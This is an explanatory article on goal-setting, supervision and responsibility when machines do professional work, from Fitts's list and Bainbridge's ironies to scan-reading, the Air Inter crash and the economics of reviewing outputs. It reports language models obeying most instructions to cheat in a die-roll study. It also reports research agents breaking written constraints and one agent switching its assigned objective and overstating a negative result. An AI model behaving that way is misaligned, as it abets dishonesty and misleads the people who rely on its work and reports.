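# Goal-setting, supervision and responsibility in automated professional work

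## How professional work is divided between people and machines

In automated professional work, a machine does part of a job that a trained person, such as a doctor, lawyer, pilot or engineer, once did in full. The person usually stays on, with different duties. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have examined this arrangement since the early 1950s, first in air traffic control and later in cockpits and process plants. The arrangement has since spread to offices and hospitals. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in fields from health care to manufacturing, found that firms deploying generative AI increasingly ask professional and technical workers to oversee a process instead of carrying it out by hand.

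Reading a chest scan involves goal-setting, execution, supervision and responsibility. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient with a lasting cough has a tumour. Goal-setting means choosing that question and deciding how soon the answer must come and how many false alarms are tolerable. Execution is the reading itself, which means going through the images, noticing a spot, working out what it is and writing that down. Once software does some of the reading, someone may supervise it by watching it run (monitoring), examining its finished report before a doctor acts on it (checking), or resuming the reading when it fails (takeover). Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome if the tumour goes unnoticed, whether morally to the patient, to a professional body or to a court.

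Without automation, one radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, can do most of this work in a single sitting, and nobody needs separate words for the parts. Software that marks suspicious spots does some of the execution but, at least officially, leaves the rest of the job unchanged, and the radiologist still signs the report. Sign-off, the formal act of approving an output, is different from checking it. A radiologist can sign after studying every image or after glancing at the software's summary, and the signature doesn't show which.

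Reading scans is also the work of a profession, which involves more than skill. A public authority or professional body licenses the people who do it. They have discretion, since rules can't cover every ambiguous shadow, and they owe a duty to the patient that may conflict with an employer's preferences. Medicine and law fit this description closely. Consultants and software engineers mostly practise without a licence, though they too exercise discretion and owe duties to clients. Work that requires discretion is hard to write down as rules for a machine. The licence and the duty make a named person responsible for the result even when the machine has done most of the execution.

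### Fitts's list of 1951

An early and still famous attempt to say which parts should go to the machine came from Paul Fitts, an American psychologist who edited a report on air navigation and traffic control in 1951. He and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of their day in eleven statements, and de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce them all. People came out ahead at:

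- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns of light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines came out ahead at:

- responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- performing repetitive, routine tasks
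- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, which includes calculation
- doing many different things at once

On a literal reading, each function goes to whichever side does it better. The chest scan then belongs almost entirely to the radiologist, who perceives the pattern, recalls similar cases, draws an inference from them and judges what to do. The machine measures the spot and calculates how much it has grown since the last scan. This division now looks dated. The 1951 authors wrote only of "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. At the time, no one had built a machine that reasoned inductively. Machine learning, in which software infers general patterns from examples, has changed that, and by 2011 de Winter and Dodou could point to computers that outdid people at face recognition and lip-reading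 under certain circumstances. With scan-reading software, perceiving patterns becomes the machine's task. Deciding whether a small spot in a frail ninety-year-old justifies a biopsy still takes judgment.

Some critics would still object if entries were moved from one column to the other. Dekker and Woods, two human factors researchers whose objections de Winter and Dodou discuss, denied that people and computers have fixed strengths. In Dekker's view, using a computer's strength to replace a human weakness also gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often ones the designer did not expect. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

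De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough theory of what engineers automate. They note that the critics, who prefer to talk of teamwork between people and machines, give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function. This objection is fair, and the list does describe much real automation, where computers collect data and run routine controls while operators diagnose and plan. But predicting which functions will be automated does not show whether a person can still do the remaining ones well.

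### Levels and functions of automation

Fitts's list assigns each function to either people or machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, where control could pass back and forth between an operator and a computer. The operator could steer each movement, hand a whole sequence to the computer, or use one of many arrangements in between. The paper's scale ranks these arrangements in ten levels. The table groups neighbouring levels and applies them to the chest scan.

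| Level | Division between person and computer | The chest scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything. | The radiologist reads the images without software. |
| 2–4 | The computer offers options, narrows them down or recommends one; the person chooses and acts. | The software proposes findings; the radiologist writes the report. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its proposal if the person approves. | The software drafts a report and sends it once the radiologist agrees. |
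| 6 | The computer acts unless the person stops it in time. | The report goes out after an hour unless the radiologist blocks it. |
| 7 | The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards. | The radiologist receives a copy of every report sent. |
| 8–9 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request (8) or when its program calls for it (9). | The radiologist sees a report after asking for it, or when the software flags the case. |
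| 10 | The computer acts and the person has no part. | No radiologist learns of the case. |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks because it changes what happens when a radiologist is inattentive. The report is delayed at level 5, and someone will probably complain, but at level 6 it goes out anyway and nobody notices the inattention unless the report is wrong.

The scale also has a weakness. It has only one dimension, so a larger role for the machine always means a smaller one for the person, and it makes it easy to give a whole job a single number. Sheridan later remarked with some concern that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected.

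*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single number with a separate level of automation for each of four functions. The first is acquiring information, which for the scan means producing the images. The second is analysing that information, by marking spots and estimating how likely each is to be cancer. The third is deciding what to do, which here means choosing between sending the patient home, repeating the scan and taking a biopsy. The fourth is carrying out the decision, by sending the report and booking the appointment. A hospital could automate the imaging and the booking almost fully, let software propose findings, and leave the choice about the biopsy entirely to a doctor.

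Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed that designers choose the levels by considering first how an arrangement affects human performance, and then factors such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. Their reason was that automation changes what people do and can place new demands on them, which is close to Dekker's complaint about Fitts.

All four functions concern carrying out the work, and none covers setting its goal or taking responsibility for it. The 1951 report used the phrase "dividing responsibility between men and machines", but its list divides abilities and tasks and does not cover who answers for a failure. Sheridan's wider theory of supervisory control includes goal-setting. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) summarise the theory in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The human supervisor plans what the machine is to do, teaches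 it the plan, monitors the result as it unfolds, intervenes when necessary and learns from each round. Of these five activities, only monitoring and intervening happen while the machine is working.

### Bainbridge's ironies

While the machine works, people monitor it and intervene when needed, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, thought they could not be relied on to do either. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little to support the person doing them. In a plant, the operator usually has to check that the automatic system is working and, when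 it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

Laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the operator's monitoring task impossible for a deeper reason. The owners installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and if it weighs more factors, faster, he cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

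Taking over from an automated system is difficult for operators who lack practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they build up that knowledge by acting and seeing what follows. An operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. Something is probably also wrong with the plant at that moment, so the job takes more skill than usual.

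Bainbridge drew two conclusions from this about the longer run. The first generation of monitors relied on skill they had gained by doing the work by hand, which their successors could not be expected to have. And the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the most spending on training. The 1951 Fitts report had already urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and had mentioned the pilot who relies too much on the autopilot. Bainbridge's short paper reasons mostly from other people's studies, and measurement is needed to determine how much skill people actually lose.

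Not all of this applies to radiologists. A plant or an aircraft keeps changing while the operator thinks, but a scan stays the same, and a doctor who doubts the software can usually spend another ten minutes on the images. Losing continuous awareness of the situation therefore matters less in radiology. The rest applies fairly directly. If the software is nearly always right, the person checking it sees few errors and has little reason to expect one in the next case. A trainee who has only ever read scans with software marks on them has no experience of reading without the marks to fall back on.

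Generative AI has revived the debate over how to divide work between people and machines. *Ironies of Generative AI*, by Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, compares recent user studies with older research on automation and attributes lost productivity partly to users' shift from producing work to evaluating it. It also finds that generative AI tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, as Bainbridge had described in earlier automation.

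Supervising machines is often dull, but not always. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". According to *Humans in the Loop*, operators in nuclear power and aerospace have jobs widely regarded as interesting and well paid, if intense, while people who mind automated equipment in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill the posts. The same study predicts that work supervising generative AI will vary in a similar way, from tedious review of machine-written content to skilled interpretation and troubleshooting.

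### Automation bias and the supervisor's position

Even a supervisor who is attentive and well practised, unlike Bainbridge's operator, can fail by relying too heavily on the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A radiologist shows the first form when she reports a marked spot as suspicious even though she sees that it is an ordinary blood vessel. She shows the second when she overlooks a visible tumour because the software did not mark it. The term applies when the person had evidence against the software's output or would have found it by looking. Agreeing with the software is not bias in itself, since the software is often right.

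Complacency occurs when people monitor an automated system less closely than they should. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Plans that justify automation by giving the supervisor other work in the time saved therefore risk causing complacency.

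How much harm either tendency does depends on how the supervisor is involved. A person may approve each action before it takes effect, which is often called "human in the loop" and is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Or a person may watch with the power to intervene, called "human on the loop", which corresponds to level 6 and to level 7 where there is still time to undo the action. The labels are not always used this way. *Humans in the Loop* applies its title phrase to people who oversee a process, whether or not they approve each step.

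In the remaining arrangement, no person takes part in the individual case, though people may still do a good deal of work around it. A hospital could let software clear scans it scores as plainly normal, require it to pass doubtful ones to a radiologist, and audit a sample every month. No doctor looks at a normal scan before the software clears it. Baum and colleagues use the term anticipatory oversight for the work done before the system acts, when a person sets rules, limits and conditions for referring a case back. Afterwards, the person inspects the results and revises the rules. Much of the human contribution has moved from supervision to goal-setting.

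The length of the task a machine can complete on its own affects which of these positions is practical. Scan-reading software produces one report, which a person can approve or reject. An AI agent, a system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input between steps, may make many choices before anyone sees a result. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour, drafting replies, declining requests and scheduling meetings. If she approves every item, she loses the time she hoped to save. If she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she may learn of a breach of confidence after the message has been sent. They propose putting more of the effort into instructions beforehand and inspection afterwards, with set conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Their argument is philosophical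 and assumes that people can write down in advance what they would have objected to at the time.

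## What people specify when they set a goal for a machine

Instructions written beforehand guide a machine only on the points they cover. A full set would state the result the person wants (the objective), the limits the machine must stay within (the constraints), how to do the work (the method), and how someone will tell whether the result is good enough (the test of success). A hospital that buys software to sort chest scans might set early detection of lung tumours as the objective. The constraint might be that the software may call back no more than one healthy patient in twenty, and the method might be to compare each scan with the patient's previous one. The test of success could be the number of tumours that turn up within a year in patients the software had cleared.

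Hardly anyone specifies all four. The software needs a threshold for flagging spots, so if the hospital says nothing about false alarms, it uses the one the supplier set. If the hospital names no test of success, the supplier's measure applies, and that may be agreement with radiologists' past reports, including those that missed tumours. An autopilot uses the settings and limits its designers chose for anything left unspecified. A system trained on examples follows the patterns in them, and an AI agent draws on its training and on what its instructions seem to imply.

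Leaving details out of a goal is often sensible. A radiologist who had to dictate every step of a reading might as well read the scan herself. Omissions become a problem when people don't know, or would rather not know, how the missing details were decided.

### Air Inter flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud with 96 people on board. The captain switched to a new approach after the controller warned that the one the crew had planned would mean a delay. Its chart gave a descent slope of 5.5 per cent, which he correctly converted into an angle of 3.3 degrees.

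The autopilot on the Air Inter A320 let the pilot set a descent either as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window, which showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, with only two digits. So "-3.3" meant a descent at 3.3 degrees, while "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, when the normal rate at that point was about 800, according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. It hit a mountainside at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at 4,300, and 87 people died.

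Investigators thought it highly probable that the captain entered an angle while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, though nobody has proved it, according to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives three possible explanations. The captain may have forgotten to change mode or pressed the wrong button. He may have meant to stay in vertical-speed mode and mechanically dialled in the number he had just briefed. The investigators considered the third explanation, that a fault corrupted a correct entry, very improbable. One button changed the horizontal and vertical modes together, and the report suggests that he may have delayed pressing it because the existing mode made it easier to follow the controller's turns.

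The captain most likely entered a number without specifying its unit, which depended on the autopilot's mode. His objective was a safe landing, and his constraints included minimum heights at nine and seven nautical miles from the Strasbourg radio beacon. Those heights were on the approach chart for the pilots to apply, and the autopilot descended through the one at nine miles. The autopilot did have an airspeed limit, and would have left vertical-speed mode at 204 knots. The captain noticed the speed at 192 knots and extended the airbrakes to slow down, apparently without asking why the aircraft was accelerating.

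Several things kept the crew from noticing the descent rate. The aircraft had turned too tightly towards the approach line, and both pilots were busy correcting its horizontal path. They also didn't call out the change of mode or the minimum heights. The panel showed the active mode, and the vertical-speed indicator had turned amber at the end of its scale. But the descent lasted less than a minute, and the aircraft dropped below the intended slope only about half a minute before the impact, so a glance at the altitude would have given little early warning. About fifteen seconds before the impact, the captain remarked that they would have to watch the descent, but the co-pilot then spoke about the horizontal path again.

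The two men had never met before that day, and the investigators found a serious lack of communication between them. Air Inter had also chosen not to fit a ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets too close to terrain, because early versions had given too many false alarms in trials. French rules did not require one.

The investigators, quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, believed that the design of the vertical-mode controls could have contributed to the accident. Later displays show the full descent rate, as "-3300". A pilot can still choose the wrong mode, but the number no longer looks like the angle he intended.

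### Reporting die rolls through a machine

The Air Inter crew almost certainly did not want what they had asked for. People may also leave an instruction vague because the vagueness suits them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using a task that behavioural scientists have long used to measure cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and reported each one. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and up to six cents for a six, so they could earn more by lying.

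The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four conditions. One group made the reports themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a machine, and each instructed it in a different way.

| Who reported | What the participant specified | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each report | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | The number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
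| A machine trained on examples | One of three datasets: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants in the three machine conditions could report for themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated under each form of instruction, and they were about as honest as delegators in the first experiment. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, in the trade publication People Managing People, gives the share of honest participants using the dial in the two experiments as 12 and 16 per cent.

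People who write rules have to state the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, while people who turn a dial towards profit specify an objective and leave the method to the machine. Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that cheating is morally easier for people who never have to spell out what they are asking for. That doesn't explain the drop from 95 to 75 per cent among the rule-writers, which the researchers had not expected. Handing over the task seems to have made some people less honest even when they had to write every step.

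The dial may exaggerate the effect. It presented profit as a legitimate choice, whereas nobody suggested profit to the people who reported for themselves. Changing the labels at the two ends made no difference, but the new labels still mentioned profit. The stakes were also small, at most sixty cents, and some participants may have treated the dial as part of a game. Dial settings and rules aren't directly comparable either, though the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. The large gap between rules and goals is hard to dismiss, but the exact percentages are probably a poor guide to how often people cheat at work.

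Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which can be as exact as a rule or as open as a dial. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote such instructions. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, while independent raters put the share at 40 per cent. The writers' figure is close to the result for rules. People Managing People applies the dial result to managers who tell a system to fill vacancies faster and leave it to work out how. The comparison is reasonable for managers who suspect that the quickest way is improper and prefer not to ask, but many managers have no such suspicion.

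A human subordinate also brings constraints that the boss did not write down. When the researchers passed on instructions to cheat fully, in the die-roll task and in a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of them, although obeying paid better. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) obeyed about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax task. All four have since been superseded, so current rates may be quite different.

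Adding a constraint helped, but how much depended on its wording. Köbis and colleagues tried a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best, and it worked better at the end of the user's instruction than in the developer's standing instructions to the model. They found this discouraging, because somebody would have to think of the right ban for every task.

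### Treatment choices in medicine

Medicine often has no agreed test of success, unlike the die-roll experiments, where everyone knew what an honest report was. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, both physicians, make this the main point of a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI already matches or exceeds doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases, but their argument is about the decision that follows the diagnosis.

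Suppose a frail ninety-year-old has a spot in her lung that is probably cancer. A biopsy could injure the lung and surgery could end what independence she has left, while a slow tumour might never trouble her. A diagnosis is right or wrong, but choosing among these options means deciding which risks this patient should accept. Guidelines give limited help because they rest on trials whose participants may have been younger and healthier, and she may care about something the trials did not measure. Parsons and Rodman conclude that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that someone must take responsibility for doing so.

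They think this has to be the clinician. A doctor who will answer for the result weighs options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and one who expects to see the patient again also considers how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. They think the clinician owns the decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in how it turns out, so signing off is not enough.

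A machine could describe the treatment options to a patient, ask how she would trade a longer life against months in hospital, and recommend the option that best fits her answers. It would have more time for the conversation than most doctors do. If this works, the choice need not be reserved for a doctor just because it depends on the patient's goals, since a doctor also has to ask her what they are.

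This is most convincing for patients who already know what they want. Many don't, and they work out their preferences while talking through options they had never considered. The wording of the questions can then affect the answers, so the doctor or machine asking them helps set the goal. Stated preferences also have gaps, like any other instruction. A patient who says she wants no more hospital stays may not have been thinking of an infection that three days on a drip would cure. A good doctor would ask her, and a machine could too, if it recognised that she hadn't meant to include such a case.

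Accountability is harder to replace. Even if a system applied the patient's preferences perfectly, nobody would answer for the result. This is a reason to keep a person responsible, but it doesn't show that she would make better decisions. Whether a stake in the outcome improves decisions is an empirical question. Sometimes it makes them worse, as when a doctor who fears a complaint orders an unnecessary scan. Parsons and Rodman make a good case for a doctor who understands the patient's goals, examines the recommendation and can defend it. But that doctor could still leave much of the questioning and calculation to a machine, so their argument rules out less delegation than their language about what doctors can never delegate suggests.

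### Who directs AI research

Delegation has probably gone furthest in AI research, and the companies that build the systems have begun to measure it. On 6 September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a well-defined task, somebody has already settled the objective and usually the test of success. According to OpenAI, people still choose research priorities, judge which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system.

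By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company sorted the agents' output with a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from deciding what to work on, through design, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that language models produce.

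That is only weak evidence for the company's statement that people set the direction. A recommendation to abandon a project may take two sentences, while the project's code may take tens of thousands of lines, so a token count makes planning look small whether a person or an agent does it. The count also does not show how much researchers relied on an agent's analysis when they made a decision themselves.

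OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeed, using an AI agent to rate the tasks and leave out those with an uncertain outcome. The estimated success rates generally rose between January and July. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions presumably corrected an agent's mistake, and others supplied something the researcher had forgotten to specify. The figure includes both kinds, although only the second is unfinished goal-setting.

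Anthropic, another AI company, has tested how well models choose the next step in a research session, which is closer to goal-setting. The best model's proposal beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to a summary on the news site gentic.news. Such a result depends heavily on who judges which step was better. Choosing the next step in a project is also easier than choosing the project, and according to the same summary, people still have to decide which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. The Decoder reports that Anthropic published a set of scenarios in June 2026. In the one Anthropic thought it was on course for, people keep control of direction while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more.

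These companies are measuring their own systems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers an outside judgement from researchers who had already spent months on the questions given to the agents. The team used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One dealt with the personas that language models adopt, and the other with detecting when new data in a table differ from the data a model learned from. Each paper's authors wrote out its research question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. Afterwards, original authors reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

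The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one two out of six and the other one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their computing set-up. The reviewers were impressed by the literature review and thought the opening hypotheses were much like their own early ideas. A similar agent had earlier built and released an iPhone app on its own, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the open-ended part of the work.

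The agents failed in several places where instructions can leave a gap. Their test of success was a paper of conference quality, but they had little sense of what evidence would meet it. They dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but settled on an approach after five hours. The set-up included an AI reviewer that never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also broke constraints that the team had written down, including the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues reran the data-detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw many of the same failures. That agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, whereas the earlier agents had left more than half unspent.

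Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The AI reviews raised many of the same objections, which is some reassurance, though they might have rejected any paper. Newer models may do better, but the team could not properly test Anthropic's strongest one because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

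In the data-detection run, the agent changed its objective. Its task was to produce a detector, but after its early attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called this a "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The instructions may have encouraged the leap, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had not found an answer.

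## When checking a machine's work is worth its cost

The people who rejected the AI agents' papers had spent months on the same research questions. Few organisations can check work that thoroughly, and one that uses a machine thousands of times a day may be unable to check every output even briefly. Whether a check is worth making depends on how often the machine is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how good the reviewer is.

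### A rule for reviewing an output

Suppose software sets the dimensions of custom metal parts that cost $10,000 each to make. A part with a wrong dimension is scrap. Before production starts, an engineer can review the dimensions and change them. Six quantities decide whether she should:

- e, the share of outputs that contain an error
- L, the loss from an error that nobody catches
- d, the share of errors the reviewer catches
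- f, the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns
- K, the loss from overturning a correct output
- c, the cost of the review

The output is wrong with probability e. The engineer then catches the error with probability d and saves L, so the expected benefit of a review is e·d·L. The output is correct with probability 1 − e, and she then spoils it with probability f at a cost of K. Her time costs c either way. Review therefore pays when

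e·d·L > c + (1 − e)·f·K

A wrong dimension ruins the part whether the machine or the engineer introduced it, so L and K are both $10,000 here. Suppose a review costs $50 and the engineer overturns 1 per cent of correct outputs.

| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $300 | $145 | $155 |
| 1% | 60% | $60 | $149 | −$89 |
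| 5% | 30% | $150 | $145 | $5 |

Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even error rate, (c + f·K) / (d·L + f·K). It is about 2.5 per cent if the engineer catches 60 per cent of errors and about 4.8 per cent if she catches 30 per cent.

The engineer's time makes up less of the cost of review than the damage she does to correct outputs. At an error rate of 1 per cent, her time costs $50 and the expected damage is $99, for a total of $149, while even a reviewer who caught every error would save only $100. If her time were free, review would still lose money at error rates below about 1.6 per cent. With her time included, training her to leave correct work alone would lower the break-even error rate to 0.8 per cent, whereas training her to catch every error would lower it only to 1.5 per cent.

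Scrap has a price, so L and K are easy to find in this example. In other work, somebody has to decide what they are. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) calls this judgement and distinguishes it from prediction, which uses known information to generate new information. A bank's software may predict that a card payment has a one in ten chance of being fraudulent. To decide whether to block the payment, the bank also has to know how much it loses by approving a fraudulent payment and how much it loses by refusing an honest customer.

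Machine learning reduces what firms spend on prediction. In the three economists' model, this raises the value of judgement as long as judgement isn't too difficult. When there are very many possible outcomes, the effect depends largely on whether better prediction lets the firm fully automate the decision. They assumed that only people could exercise judgement. That assumption looks less safe now that language models readily suggest figures for both losses. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, also concluded that people will delegate some decisions that human input would have improved. This can be sensible, since the improvement may be worth less than the person's time.

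### What the rule leaves out

Rare catastrophes are easy to miss in an average loss. If one error in 500 led to a part failing in service at a cost of $10 million, the average loss per error would be about $30,000, and review would be worth its cost even at an error rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, however, such a failure would occur only about once in 50,000 parts, so the company's records might not include one. And if a single failure could bankrupt the company, the average loss is a poor basis for deciding whether to review.

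The rule also treats errors as separate. Software that reads inches as millimetres gets a whole batch wrong, and an engineer who notices this on the first part saves the rest, but she misses every error if she works from the same mislabelled drawing as the software. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out that nobody can generally ensure that a person and an algorithm make independent estimates. People are also bad at allowing for the information they share with a machine, as the economist Alex Moehring said in an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy. They may take the machine's agreement as confirmation when both relied on the same evidence.

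Reviews have later benefits, too. Staff may set up the software more carefully if they know a colleague will look at the results. Each error the colleague finds can help to correct the software, and finding errors keeps her in practice. Reviews also supply the estimate of e. A company that stops checking will not notice when the error rate rises from 1 per cent to 5 if mistakes stay hidden for years. These are good reasons to keep reviewing a random sample even when reviewing everything isn't worth the cost.

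### Comparing people and AI with either alone

Few organisations have measured d and f for their own reviewers, but experiments that compare a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together give some idea of whether human involvement helps. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

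On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Judged only on the measured outcomes, it would usually have been better to use just one of the two.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI's help 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the AI also scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. In more than 95 per cent of the systems the person made the final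 decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. This would mean that human review works worst on the tasks machines do best, which are also the tasks employers are most likely to have automated.

Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, made up about 85 per cent of the results and showed an average loss of 0.27. Creation tasks, such as writing or making images, showed an average gain of 0.19. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to be confident that the gain was real, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creation tasks may have done better because they contain routine parts that an AI can fill in, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the work between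 them in advance.

The sample excluded tasks that neither the person nor the machine could do alone, and it provides little evidence about arrangements that researchers haven't tested in an experiment. Where the law requires a doctor or judge to decide, the relevant comparison is between the combination and the person alone, and the combination usually did better.

Most of these systems were older than today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI, drawing 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Dividing the work into separate parts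 was associated with better results on both measures. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. The studies differed widely, so these associations don't prove that dividing the work or adding explanations caused the improvement.

AI agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records and extracted the data for the update. The authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second agent, built on a different family of models, checked more and mostly agreed with the first. But two models can make the same mistake, so the number of errors in the data is unknown. Agreement with the 2024 findings, which people had extracted by hand, is probably a better reason to trust the overall pattern.

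### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Reviewing everything wastes effort if someone can tell in advance where the errors are likely to be. Suppose half of the metal parts are simple, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and half are complicated, with an error rate of 9.5 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, and reviewing every part gains $155 per part made. Reviewing only the complicated parts gains about $215 per part made, with half as many reviews.

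Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a policy of this kind on fact-checking. Members of the public, who could search the web, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

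In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after being shown the AI's assessment. They did better than the AI when its assessment was uncertain, getting 62 per cent right where it was no better than chance. But when the AI estimated the probability that a statement was true at below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better by following it. The researchers used these results to design several policies and tested them on about 2,000 new participants.

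| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, without its assessment | 74.7% |
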